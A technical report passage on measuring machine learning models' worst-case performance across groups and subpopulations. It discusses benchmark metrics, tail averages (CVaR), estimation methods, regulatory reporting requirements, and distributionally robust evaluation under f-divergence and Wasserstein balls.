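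A stronger starting model has helped more. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) starts from CLIP, a network trained on images paired with captions. Ordinary further training on the satellite data gave 40.2% accuracy in the worst region, and the best methods, including a simple penalty on changes to the network's internal representations, reached 42.8%. Switching to CLIP therefore appears to have added about ten points, and the choice of training method less than three. The same models reached about 69% on the benchmark's in-distribution test images, but the gap from the worst region reflects differences in both time and region.

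On comments, standard training is about where it was. Ravuru and Srivastava measured 92.6% on average and 59.0% in the worst group for BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. RoBERTa, its more thoroughly pretrained successor, did worse, at 55.7%. Their best results came from retraining only the last layer on balanced groups, which gave 71.8% for BERT and 72.1% for RoBERTa. BERT's average fell by less than two points. But *Wilds* had already reported 70.0% for group DRO, the method that trains on the loss of the worst named group, so progress since then has been slight. (Average accuracy is also an incomplete measure of the cost, since a higher worst-group accuracy can come with lower precision.)

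### One name for several measures

"Worst-group accuracy" on the comment dataset CivilComments can refer to different calculations. Ravuru and Srivastava use the 16 overlapping groups of the original benchmark, as does *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026). *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) counts only groups with at least 100 examples. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) draws its own sample from the underlying comments. It assigns each comment to the first identity mentioned, which avoids overlap but counts a comment about Black women under only one identity. It also drops groups with fewer than 50 examples, including Hindus and atheists. Of its 20,000 test comments, 18,217 mention no identity.

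*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) groups comments in two ways. The first uses eight identities. The second uses four groups, formed by splitting comments by label and by whether they mention any of the identities. The smallest group in the training data has 1,003 comments in the first version and 12,731 in the second. Larger groups give steadier estimates, but merging groups can hide a failure. When groups do not overlap, the accuracy of a merged group is a weighted average of the accuracies of its parts, so merging can raise the worst-group score but never lower it.

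The effect on published figures can be large. With eight identities, that paper reports a worst-group accuracy of 74.0% for its method, SCER, which discourages a network from representing misleading features. Ravuru and Srivastava also tested SCER with BERT and got 67.1%. For standard training, the SCER paper reports 85.4% average and 63.7% worst-group accuracy, while Ravuru and Srivastava report 92.6% and 59.0%. The papers used different training sets (148,304 comments and about 269,000), and Ravuru and Srivastava replaced the identity labels given to SCER with text patterns that their own software had found. Given these differences, the seven-point gap is little evidence about the method, and comparisons within one paper are much safer than comparisons between two.

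The same formula can measure different things on different datasets. In Waterbirds, each class contains a common group and a rare one, so a low worst-group score suggests that the model relies on the background. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that in CivilComments non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones for every identity, so the main imbalance is between labels. A low score there may only mean that the model misses toxic comments of all kinds. It helps to know which group scored lowest. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, that group was non-toxic comments that mention Black people, with an accuracy of 44.0%. Mislabelling such comments as toxic is the failure the benchmark's designers were worried about.

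A "worst" accuracy can also be confusing when it is an average of minimums. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* averages minimum accuracies over attributes, then averages the results over five datasets to get its headline "worst" accuracy. The 47.9% it reports for TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables, is an average of values ranging from 31.1% to 58.3%. The paper's method raises "mean" accuracy from 73.8% to 79.3%, but that mean is group-balanced, so the increase does not establish that ordinary accuracy also rose.

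Some exclusions are less visible. The standard software for the satellite data leaves a region labelled "Other" out of the minimum across regions. On the wildlife data, Jiang and colleagues found accuracy at the worst camera location almost meaningless, so they reported the mean over the 35 locations with at least 50 images. To compare two scores, a reader therefore needs the name of the measure, the list of groups, the minimum group size and the order of averaging.

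### Official tests and legal requirements

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software by demographic group. Its main study of the subject, by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka in 2019, covered 189 algorithms and more than 18 million photographs. NIST applies one decision threshold to everybody and computes two error rates for each group: how often the software matches photographs of two different people (false positives), and how often it fails to match two photographs of the same person (false negatives). False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

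Ratios make sense here because the error rates are low. If the software wrongly matches one pair in 100,000 in one group and one in 1,000 in another, the gap is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but people in the second group face 100 times the risk. But the lowest rate may be based on only a few errors, and dividing by it makes the ratio unstable. In a 2022 follow-up, Grother considered dividing the worst group's rate by the geometric mean over all groups, which depends less on any single group's rate.

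The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to examine their data for possible biases. Their technical documentation must give the system's accuracy both overall and for the specific groups of people it is meant for. Where appropriate, the system's instructions must also include its performance on those groups. The Act sets no minimum score and no rule for combining the group scores. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products already under EU safety law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

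In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued nonbinding draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. It recommends that manufacturers report performance by patient characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity, alongside the overall results. A demographic breakdown would have done little to reveal the weakness of the pneumothorax model described earlier, which performed worse on patients without a chest drain.

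## The worst subpopulation above a chosen size

A worst-group score covers only the groups on the evaluator's list. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) instead have the evaluator choose a set of attributes Z, such as age, race and income, and a minimum share α of the data, such as 10%. The score is the model's highest risk on any subpopulation that can be defined by Z and makes up at least α of the data.

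This criterion covers intersections that the evaluator did not list in advance. If Z contains age, race and income, then every combination of them that reaches the minimum share counts as a subpopulation, such as low-income Asian patients between 47 and 63. Z can also include continuous attributes without the evaluator having to cut them into bands. Li and colleagues found that the error of a model predicting doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, varied significantly across combinations of age and race. Splitting the patients by age alone or race alone did not show this pattern.

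### From the definition to a tail average

Write μ(Z) for the conditional risk, the model's expected loss on cases with the attribute values Z. Let P be the distribution of Z in the data. A subpopulation Q belongs to the family if P is a mixture of Q and some remainder Q′,

P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, with a ≥ α

The score W_α is the highest value of the mean of μ(Z) under any such Q.

If a subpopulation Q makes up a fraction α of the data distribution P, then P = αQ + (1 − α)Q′, where Q′ is the distribution of the rest. The remainder (1 − α)Q′ cannot be negative, so αQ cannot exceed P anywhere. This means any part of the data can have at most 1/α times its original share in Q. With α = 0.2, for example, a cell that holds 10% of the data can make up at most half of Q.

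To maximize the mean risk under these caps, we give the cell with the highest conditional risk as much weight as its cap allows, then do the same for the next worst cell, and so on until the weights add up to one. This uses exactly the worst fraction α of the data, so W_α is the mean of the conditional risks over that fraction, also called their tail average or CVaR.

Suppose Z divides the data into ten cells of equal size. The model's error rate is 2% in five cells, 5% in three, 20% in one and 40% in the last.

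| Minimum share α | Worst subpopulation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All ten cells | 8.5% |
| 0.5 | The 40% and 20% cells and the three 5% cells | 15% |
| 0.2 | The 40% and 20% cells | 30% |
| 0.15 | The 40% cell and half of the 20% cell | 33.3% |
| 0.1 | The 40% cell | 40% |

At α = 0.2, there are 1,013 ways to combine two or more whole cells, but sorting the cells once avoids checking each one separately.

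The same number is also the solution of a much smaller problem, which optimisation researchers call the dual:

W_α = the minimum over η of { η + (1/α) × E[(μ(Z) − η)₊] }

Here η is a threshold, E is the mean over all the data, and (x)₊ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. For any threshold, the risk of any subpopulation in the family is at most η plus the subpopulation's mean excess above η. Because of the caps, that mean excess is at most 1/α times the mean excess over all the data. So every threshold gives an upper bound on the score. The bound is exact when η separates the worst α of the data from the rest, since the worst subpopulation then contains everything above η at full weight and nothing below it.

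In the example with α = 0.2, a threshold of 2% gives a bound of 34.5%, any threshold from 5% to 20% gives 30%, and a threshold of 40% gives 40%. A threshold of zero gives 8.5% / 0.2 = 42.5%, which is the limit R / p_g from the start of this report for a group with a fifth of the data. The tail average is lower than this limit because it also accounts for how the risk varies between cells.

### Conditional risks and single losses

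The tail average of single losses differs from the worst-case subpopulation risk. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) separates the two sources of randomness in a loss, which are the case drawn and the outcome for that case. The tail average of single losses mixes the two. The worst-case subpopulation risk is found by averaging over outcomes first and then taking the tail across cases or subgroups.

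The difference is large for the 0-1 loss. In the ten-cell example, the worst 20% of individual losses include all the model's mistakes, which make up 8.5% of the data, and the rest are correct answers. Their mean is 42.5%, regardless of how the mistakes are distributed across cells. This score depends only on average error, so it cannot rank models differently than average error does. The mean of the worst conditional risks is 30%, and it depends on whether the mistakes are concentrated in a few cells.

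### The certificate

An evaluator who cannot decide on a minimum share can choose the highest acceptable risk instead. Li and colleagues define α* as the smallest share at which the score is still acceptable, and call it a certificate of robustness. If the ten-cell model may err on at most 30% of cases, α* is 0.2. A limit of 15% raises it to 0.5, and a limit of 10% raises it to about 0.81. No share qualifies for a limit below 8.5%, because even the average error is too high.

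A smaller α* is better. An α* of 0.2 guarantees that the error rate is at most 30% in every subpopulation with at least a fifth of the data. A large α* means that the error rate can exceed the limit even in a majority of the data, but not that most smaller groups exceed it. In the example, half the data has an error rate of 2%.

The certificate also helps in comparing models. Suppose a rival errs on 10% of the cases in every cell. Its average is worse than the first model's 8.5%, but its score is 10% at every α, which is better than the first model's score whenever α is below 0.81. The choice between them depends on whether subpopulations smaller than about four fifths of the data matter, and they nearly always do.

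### Estimating the score

With ten large cells, an analyst could estimate the conditional risk in each cell by averaging its losses. When Z includes continuous attributes, or dozens of discrete ones, almost every case has its own combination of values, so most combinations have only one observed loss and the analyst can't estimate their conditional risks this way.

To solve this, Li and colleagues split the evaluation data, none of which the model may have trained on, into an auxiliary part and a main part. They use the auxiliary part to fit a function μ̂ that predicts the loss from Z, minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual losses. The conditional risk is the function with the smallest expected squared difference, so any standard regression method will work. They then apply μ̂ to every case in the main part and use the dual formula to calculate the tail average of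 the predictions.

This "plug-in" estimate, which Li and colleagues' 2021 conference version used, carries over the errors of μ̂. The 2024 version adds a correction, the average over the main part of

τ̂(Z) × (actual loss − μ̂(Z))

where τ̂(Z) is 1/α for cases whose predicted risk is above the threshold and 0 for the others. The correction measures how far off the predictions were in the selected subpopulation. It removes what statisticians call the first-order error, the part that is proportional to the error of μ̂, and leaves a much smaller remainder.

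If the threshold selects exactly a share α of the main part, the predictions cancel and the corrected estimate equals the average actual loss of the selected cases. The fitted function is then used only to choose which cases count as the worst.

Suppose the fitted function predicts error rates of 30% and 10% for the two worst cells instead of 40% and 20%. At α = 0.2 the plug-in estimate is 20%. Both predictions are 10 points too low, so the correction adds 10 points and restores the true score of 30%. The correction cannot fix a wrong ranking. If the function ranks one of the 5% cells above the 20% cell, the corrected estimate is the mean of 40% and 5%, or 22.5%.

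Apart from sampling noise, errors in the ranking can lower the estimated risk of the worst subpopulation but not raise it, because the selected cases are themselves a subpopulation of the right size and their risk cannot exceed that of the worst one. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) proves the equivalent result for estimating the average effect of a policy on the people it harms most, where a poor fit makes the harm look smaller than it is. A high corrected score is therefore strong evidence of a weakness, while a low one may only mean that the regression failed to detect it.

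To use all the data, Li and colleagues divide them into several folds. Each fold in turn serves as the main part while the others serve as the auxiliary part, and the final estimate is the average over the folds. This procedure, called cross-fitting, prevents a case's own loss from affecting whether it is selected. If the same losses were used for both steps, the function could select cases that had a high loss by chance, and the estimate would be too high.

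### What the guarantees need

Li and colleagues prove that the error of the corrected estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of evaluation cases, and that the usual confidence intervals are valid for large samples. The fitted function may converge more slowly, but its error and the error of the estimated threshold must both shrink faster than n^(−1/3). For the function, this condition applies to the largest error over all values of Z, not the average error, so it is hard to meet when Z has many attributes.

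The proof also requires the conditional risks to vary smoothly around the threshold. The ten-cell example does not meet this condition, because no cell has a risk between 5% and 20%. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) suggest adding a little random noise to the fitted risks when the attributes are discrete. The noise introduces a small bias that the user controls.

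Li and colleagues prove finite-sample error bounds for bounded losses and extend the results to some unbounded losses. One of the bounds depends on the complexity of Z only through how well μ̂ predicts losses on new cases, so it can still be useful when Z contains images or text and μ̂ is a large neural network. However, if no function of the chosen type can match the true conditional risk, the bound includes that mismatch however much data there is.

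All these bounds are divided by α, so small subpopulations need more data. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) shows that some increase of this kind is unavoidable. Even when the quantity of interest is directly observable, estimating a tail average to a given accuracy takes, in the worst case, about 1/α times as many cases as estimating a mean, or 20 times as many at α = 0.05. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) explains this intuitively by noting that with 10,000 cases and a 5% tail, only 500 cases are informative.

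Li and colleagues checked whether their estimates converged in a simulation with α = 0.3, in which the rule linking features to labels reversed for the 5% of cases with the highest values of one attribute. The true score was 0.647, and the estimates from 40 repeated runs approached it as the sample grew from 1,000 to 256,000 cases.

### A dispute about the correction

Subbaswamy and colleagues had published a similar estimator with the same form of correction. Both teams drew on *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (Jeong and Namkoong, 2020), which had derived such a correction for treatment effects. The estimators differ in how they estimate the threshold η. Li and colleagues find it by minimising the dual formula on the main part of the data, whereas Subbaswamy and colleagues fit it, like μ̂, on the auxiliary part and then insert it into the formula.

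Li and colleagues object that this kind of estimator must correct for errors in both quantities. They write that the competing estimator does not appear to be debiased, that the proof for it is incorrect, and that the large-sample result is therefore wrong.

The objection to the estimator itself looks mistaken. When η changes slightly, the expression in the dual formula changes at the rate

1 − (share of the data with conditional risk above η) / α

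At the correct threshold η, that share equals α, so the score's rate of change with η is zero. A small error in η therefore affects the score only through its square and needs no further correction. In the ten-cell example, any threshold between 5% and 20% gives the same answer. Kallus also fits the threshold separately and proves, for treatment effects, that small errors in it have no first-order effect. The published proof by Subbaswamy and colleagues may still contain the errors that Li and colleagues describe, but the method seems sound.

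### Warfarin doses

The right dose of warfarin can differ between patients by a factor of ten, and doctors usually find it by trial and error. Li and colleagues used records of 4,788 patients whose correct dose was known. Earlier research on these data had found that a linear model predicted the dose at least as well, on average, as more complicated methods. They asked whether the linear model also performed well for the patients whose doses it predicted least accurately.

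They compared linear regression with ridge regression, random forests and boosted decision trees. The loss was the squared error in predicting the square root of the dose, and Z contained every available feature, including demographics, genetic markers and medical history. To choose a minimum share, they looked at patients aged 50 or over and found that the smallest racial group among them made up 5% of the data.

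The linear model matched the other three on the worst subpopulation at every share down to 5%, so choosing the simpler model did not reduce accuracy in the tail. But all four models did badly there. Their loss on the worst 5% was up to six times the average. Because the loss is squared error, the typical error was up to about 2.4 times as large.

If prediction errors were normally distributed with the same spread for every patient, the largest 5% of squared errors would average 5.6 times the overall mean by chance, so a factor of six would not be surprising for individual losses. The finding matters because the score uses conditional risks, which should average out chance differences between individual patients. That holds only if the regression has not learned noise, and 5% of the whole dataset is only about 240 patients.

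### Satellite images

The second experiment used satellite images from the WILDS benchmark. Li and colleagues imagined an analyst who has images from before 2013 and must choose a model for future ones. Three of the four candidates started from networks pretrained on ImageNet: a DenseNet with standard training, a DenseNet trained with a penalty meant to make its features work equally well in every domain (IRM), and a DPN-68 network. The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, averaged the weights of the original CLIP network with those of a copy trained further on satellite images.

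The researchers chose the mixing proportion so that the CLIP model's accuracy on past images matched that of the others, at about 60%. Its loss was the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct category and is therefore very high for confident mistakes. These are the results on 11,483 past images and 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018:

| Model | Past accuracy | Past loss | Future accuracy | Future loss | Future accuracy, Africa | Future loss, Africa |
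|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, standard | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

An analyst who chose by average loss on past images would have picked the IRM model, which had the lowest accuracy on future images. CLIP WiSE-FT had by far the best worst-case score, also computed only on past images, and its lead grew as α shrank. On future images, it had the highest accuracy and the lowest loss, both overall and in Africa.

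The contrast with average loss is partly a product of the experiment's design, however. The CLIP model's average loss was originally 1.6, much lower than any other model's. Li and colleagues rescaled its probabilities to raise its loss to that of the worst other model, to test whether the score would still identify it as robust. Without the rescaling, average loss would have selected the same model.

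The rescaling probably also helped the CLIP model's worst-case score. Its loss in Africa was only 0.3 higher than its loss on past images, although its accuracy was 23 points lower, which suggests that the rescaling had made its probabilities much less confident. Low confidence limits how high the loss can be on any image. A model that gave all 62 categories the same probability would have a loss of 4.13 on every image, and therefore the same score at every α. That is lower than the losses of all three rival models in Africa, even though its predictions would not depend on the image. The rescaling cannot explain the CLIP model's higher future accuracy, because it does not change which category is most probable.

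Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with two weaker networks, each matched to a CLIP mixture with about the same accuracy and average loss. At α = 0.1, CLIP scored 3.47 against 5.05 for a ResNet-18, and 3.54 against 6.07 for a VGG-11. CLIP's future accuracy was 45% against the ResNet-18's 40%, and 48% against the VGG-11's 45%, so the model with the lower score did better each time. But all these comparisons were between a CLIP model and a network pretrained on ImageNet, so they are closer to one finding about CLIP than to several independent tests of the score.

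The fitted function also underestimated the most extreme losses, at least for the standard DenseNet. Li and colleagues argue that this makes their comparison conservative, because the underestimation was more severe for the models that already came out worse. The scores are therefore not reliable as upper limits. The future images were also not a subpopulation of the past ones, so the experiment tested whether the score ranks models well, not whether its guarantee holds.

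### Coherent risk measures

The tail average is also known in finance as expected shortfall, and it belongs to a class called coherent risk measures. A risk measure summarises a varying loss in one number. It is coherent if it meets four conditions. A model with lower risk everywhere must not get a higher score. Adding the same amount to every risk must add that amount to the score. Multiplying every risk by a positive factor must multiply the score by the same factor. Averaging the risks of two models must not give a score above the average of their scores.

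Percentiles fail the last condition. Suppose two models are each always wrong on a separate 8% of the data and always right elsewhere. The 90th percentile of conditional risk is zero for both. A system that picks one of the models at random for each case errs half the time on 16% of the data, so its 90th percentile is 50%, even though it makes no more mistakes than either model and spreads them more evenly. The tail average at α = 0.1 falls from 80% to 50%.

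Under mild technical conditions, a risk measure is coherent exactly when it equals the worst mean loss over some family of distributions. The worst-case criteria in this report and the coherent measures of finance are therefore largely the same objects. Li and colleagues use a known theorem to show that tail averages are the building blocks. They consider the measures that depend only on how conditional risk is distributed, and not on which cells have which risk. Every coherent measure of this kind comes from averaging W_α over different values of α, and then taking the worst result over a set of possible weightings. (The theorem assumes that the underlying probability can be divided as finely as one likes.)

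Evaluators can soften the criterion by averaging the model's average error with its score at α = 0.2. For the ten-cell model, this gives (8.5% + 30%) / 2, or 19.25%. The result is also the worst case over a different family, in which each cell's share can at most triple or halve, so no cell can disappear. An evaluator who finds the original family too extreme may find this one easier to defend.

### Choosing the attributes and the share

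The score can detect a failure only if Z contains an attribute related to it. If the data in the ten-cell example lacked the attribute that separates the 40% cell from one of the 2% cells, the two would merge into one cell with an error rate of 21%. The score at α = 0.1 would then drop from 40% to 21%, even though the model had not changed.

Kallus used data from an experiment with job seekers in France to analyse a hypothetical switch from privately run to publicly run counselling. On average, the switch raised the share of people with a job within six months by 1.2 percentage points, which might have been due to chance. Using a rich set of attributes, Kallus found with 90% confidence that the average effect was negative in a subpopulation making up 56% of the participants. Using the same method with only age, school completion, African origin and residence in the Paris region, Kallus found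 no significant harm.

Adding attributes to Z brings the conditional risks closer to the losses on single cases, and the worst subpopulation then consists more of cases that are hard for any model. On the satellite images, adding the correct category to Z made all the models' scores much worse, because some categories are much harder than others. Using only region and year gave milder scores. Li and colleagues consider the choice of Z a strength of the method, since it can reflect what an evaluator cares about. But it also gives a developer considerable freedom to pick a Z that produces a good score, so Z should be fixed before anyone sees the results.

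Jeong and Namkoong recommend choosing α based on the size of the groups one wants to protect, the bias one expects in the data collection, and the number of cases available. If the data underrepresent some people, α should be smaller. A group that makes up 10% of the users but 2% of the data is protected only if α is at most 0.02, and the estimates are least precise at such small values. Plotting the score over a range of α values avoids committing to one and shows whether the ranking of the models depends on that choice.

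### Implausible worst cases

The worst subpopulation may be one that could never occur on its own. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) describes a model that diagnoses a disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. The paper considers changes in how doctors order tests while the patients stay the same. In its example, every healthy patient in the worst 20% subpopulation gets the test and no sick patient does, which happens in no real hospital.

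The caps allow very large changes in behaviour even at a share of 20% (α = 0.2), where any probability can grow to five times its size, up to a maximum of one. If healthy patients have at least a 20% chance of getting the test and sick patients have at least a 20% chance of not getting it, then in the worst case every healthy patient can be tested and no sick patient tested.

As with named groups, the score describes real cases on which the model does badly now, but it may be far too pessimistic as a forecast for a new hospital.

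Subbaswamy and colleagues made the forecast more realistic by holding some variables fixed. They studied a model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, using 10,000 held-out emergency patients from one hospital. When any feature could shift, the worst subpopulation's age distribution was very different from the real one. They therefore required the subpopulation to have the same demographics and sepsis rate as the full sample, and let only clinicians' ordering of a laboratory test vary.

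The researchers then checked the result at a second hospital with similar patients, where doctors ordered the test for 23% of patients instead of 11%. In the first hospital's data, the worst subpopulation with a 23% ordering rate made up 39% of the data. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to its estimated accuracy for that subpopulation, and well within the estimate's 95% confidence interval. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison, and the researchers needed the second hospital's ordering rate to choose the subpopulation size.

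As the worst subpopulation's share shrank, the link between having sepsis and getting the test became weaker. Subbaswamy and colleagues concluded from this that the model would do worse in hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. A developer could put that warning on a label.

Thams and colleagues prefer to drop the minimum share. They describe the shift by a few numbers, such as how much the log-odds of getting a test rise or fall for sick and for healthy patients, and search for the worst case within a limit on those numbers. Without a limit, the worst case is again the hospital that tests only the healthy. Someone still has to judge how large a change is plausible, but a doctor can probably judge a change in testing rates more easily than a minimum share of a population. Neither approach can evaluate a model on situations that are missing from the data. As Subbaswamy and colleagues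 point out, one cannot tell from emergency department records how a model will do in intensive care.

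## Worst cases within a distance of the test data

A minimum subpopulation share limits how far the test distribution can move from the data. An evaluator can instead choose a measure of distance between distributions and find the model's worst performance on any distribution within a fixed radius of the data. This requires no list of groups or attributes, but the choice of distance determines which changes are considered. The two most common choices are f-divergences, which allow changes in how much each existing case counts, and Wasserstein distances, which allow cases to move to nearby inputs.

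### Reweighting the cases

Let P be the distribution of the data and Q a possible test distribution. The weight r of a case is its probability under Q divided by its probability under P, so a case with r = 2 is twice as common under Q. An f-divergence is the average of some function of these weights:

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(r)]

The function f is convex (it curves upwards) and f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero when every weight is 1 and grows as the weights become more uneven. Taking f(r) = (r − 1)² gives the Pearson divergence, and f(r) = r log r gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) shows that the tail average of single losses fits the same scheme, with an f that is zero for weights up to 1/α and infinite above.

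A radius is easier to interpret when compared with the effect of dropping part of the data. If Q keeps only a share p of the data, each remaining case has weight 1/p and the Pearson divergence is 1/p − 1. A ball of radius 0.5 therefore includes every Q that keeps two thirds of the data in this way, but none that keeps less. Restricting the data to a group with a 5% share gives a divergence of 19. Duchi and Namkoong regard how to choose f and the radius as an open question.

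Reweighting can represent any change in the mix of cases, such as a larger share of older patients. It can also represent some changes in how the label depends on the inputs. If some loan applicants with a given income repaid and others defaulted, putting more weight on the defaulters raises the default rate at that income. But a case with zero probability under P keeps zero probability under Q. In practice the analyst has a finite test set instead of P, so no distribution in the family includes cases missing from that set, such as images from a new scanner.

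### Moving the cases

A Wasserstein distance starts from a cost c for changing one case into another, for example the distance between two images. A transport plan γ says how much probability to move from each case to each other case, so that P turns into Q. The distance of order p is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W_p(Q, P) = (minimum over γ of E_γ[c^p])^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the mean distance moved, so a few cases may move a long way. As p grows without limit, the distance approaches the largest single move in the plan.

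A ball of radius ε under this last version lets every case move by up to ε, independently of the others. The worst-case risk is then the mean, over cases, of the highest loss within ε of each case. With the 0-1 loss, this is the share of cases that the model already gets wrong or would get wrong after a change of at most ε. It is the error rate under adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) draw the same contrast in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, relating Wasserstein balls to adversarial examples and f-divergence balls to adversarial reweighting.

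A model with a lower average error than another can have a higher worst-case error when each test case may be moved by up to a distance ε. Suppose one model misclassifies 5 of 100 test images and could be made to misclassify 12 more by changes of at most ε, while a second misclassifies 8 and could be made to misclassify 3 more. The first model has the lower average error (5% compared with 8%) but the higher worst-case error (17% compared with 11%).

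Small moves are a reasonable model of sensor noise, slight blur or rounding in a patient's measurements, but a poor one of a change in the mix of very different cases. For example, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, set the cost of changing a label to infinity, so no ball of any radius contains a distribution with a larger share of waterbirds than the data.

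The meaning of ε also depends on the cost function. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change most of its pixel values, but few viewers would notice. Jo and colleagues therefore measure distance between the representations in the network's second-to-last layer. This is sensible for training one network, but it makes scores hard to compare between networks, because distance would be measured differently for each one. Computation is another obstacle. According to Duchi and Namkoong, Wasserstein problems have tractable forms only under restrictive conditions, whereas f-divergence problems remain manageable on large datasets.

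### Why reweighting single cases keeps the ranking

The ten-cell example in the previous section showed that, under the 0-1 loss, the tail average of single losses depends only on average error. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, give the exact relation. If each case may have up to 1/α times its original weight, the worst-case error of a model with average error R is

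min(1, R/α)

This follows because each mistake has a loss of 1 and each correct answer has a loss of 0. If R is less than α, the worst reweighting gives every mistake the maximum weight of 1/α. Mistakes then make up R/α of the distribution and correct answers make up the rest, so the error is R/α. If R is at least α, there are enough mistakes to fill the whole distribution, and the error is 100%.

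| α | Model with 5% average error | Model with 8% average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 40% |
| 0.08 | 62.5% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% |

The model with fewer mistakes is never behind. As α shrinks, the score even loses information, since both models end at 100%.

Hu and colleagues prove a general version for f-divergence balls. For any two models and any such ball, if the first model's worst-case error is below 100%, it is lower than the second model's exactly when the first model has the lower average error. If the first model's worst-case error is 100%, every model with the same or a higher average error also has a worst-case error of 100%.

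The proof first simplifies the worst reweighting by replacing the weights of all mistakes with their mean and doing the same for the correct answers. This does not change the error, and because f is convex, it cannot increase the divergence. The worst case therefore needs only two weights, one for mistakes and one for correct answers, and these depend on the model only through R. A model with more mistakes can reach any given error with weights closer to 1, so its error can go higher before the weights leave the ball.

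If the Pearson divergence from the test data is at most δ, the worst-case error is R + √(δR(1 − R)), capped at 100%, where R is the average error on the test data. With δ = 0.5, average errors of 5% and 8% correspond to worst-case errors of 20.4% and 27.2%.

A developer could use such a score to choose a model's settings. Hu and colleagues observe that, with the 0-1 loss, the developer would then pick the settings with the lowest average error on the original distribution, just as in ordinary validation.

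### Where the result does not apply

The proof requires that each case can be weighted separately. With named groups, all the cases in a group must have the same weight, whether the model got them right or wrong. Models A and B from the start of this report both have an average error of 5%, but their worst-group errors are 5% and 43%.

Hu and colleagues propose a score that reweights whole groups within an f-divergence ball. For the Pearson divergence and a fairly small radius δ, it equals

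R + √δ × √(Σ p_g (R_g − R)²)

where p_g and R_g are the share and risk of group g. The second square root is the standard deviation of the group risks. With δ = 0.5, model A's score stays at 5%, while model B's rises to 11.2%, from a mixture in which the small group has grown from 5% to about 20%. This is a softer criterion than the maximum over groups.

Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on eight datasets, with a KL radius of 0.5. Training against the worst reweighting of single cases gave a higher average test error than standard training on all eight. Their theorem implies that it also did no better on the worst-case error it was meant to reduce. Training against the worst reweighting of whole classes lowered the corresponding worst-case error on seven of the eight datasets. On the Adult census data, that error fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, while average error rose from 15.3% to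 18.7%.

The result also does not apply when the attributes are coarser than the individual case. The score of Li and colleagues, described in the previous section, reweights conditional risks, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. This is why a model with an average error of 8.5% could have a worse tail than one with 10%. The advantage disappears if the attributes Z become too fine. If the image determines the label and Z contains the whole image, every conditional risk is 0 or 1, and the score is R/α again.

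When a loss takes more than two values, models with the same average loss can have different worst-case losses because their mistakes differ in size. For example, a forecast that is always off by 2 has a mean squared error of 4, and so does one that is exact on 96% of cases and off by 10 on the rest. At α = 0.2, the tail average is the mean over the worst 20% of cases, which is 4 for the first forecast and 20 for the second. But a single mistyped record can have a very large squared error, and worst-case weighting multiplies its influence. Hu and colleagues warn that training on such a criterion needs data free of outliers, and the same caution applies to scoring.

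Randomised models can have an expected loss between 0 and 1 on a single case, even in classification. Zhai and colleagues describe five classifiers, each 90% accurate, at least four of which are right on every case. Each classifier alone has a worst-case error of 100% at α = 0.1. A system that picks one of the five at random for each case has at most a 20% chance of being wrong on any case, so its worst-case error is 20%. Its expected number of mistakes is the same as that of a single classifier. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether one prefers a small risk for many people to certain failure for a few.

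In all these exceptions, the new information comes from the structure of the family or of the loss. Groups and attributes add information about which cases are likely to become more common together, and a Wasserstein ball adds information about which inputs are similar. A ball that permits any reweighting of single cases adds neither, so its worst case just shifts weight onto the cases the model gets wrong.

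### Wider families need more data

For losses with many values, an f-divergence ball does give new information, but a wide one makes the score harder to estimate. Duchi and Namkoong study families in which f grows like r^k for large weights, with k above 1. A smaller k makes large weights cheaper and, for a given radius, the family wider. Writing k* = k/(k − 1), they show that the worst-case risk is

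minimum over η of { c × (E[(loss − η)₊^k*])^(1/k*) + η }

where c depends on k and the radius. This resembles the formula for the tail average, but it raises the excess above the threshold η to a power. For k = 2 it uses the root mean square of the excess. For k = 1.5 it uses the cube root of the mean cube, which depends much more on rare, very high losses.

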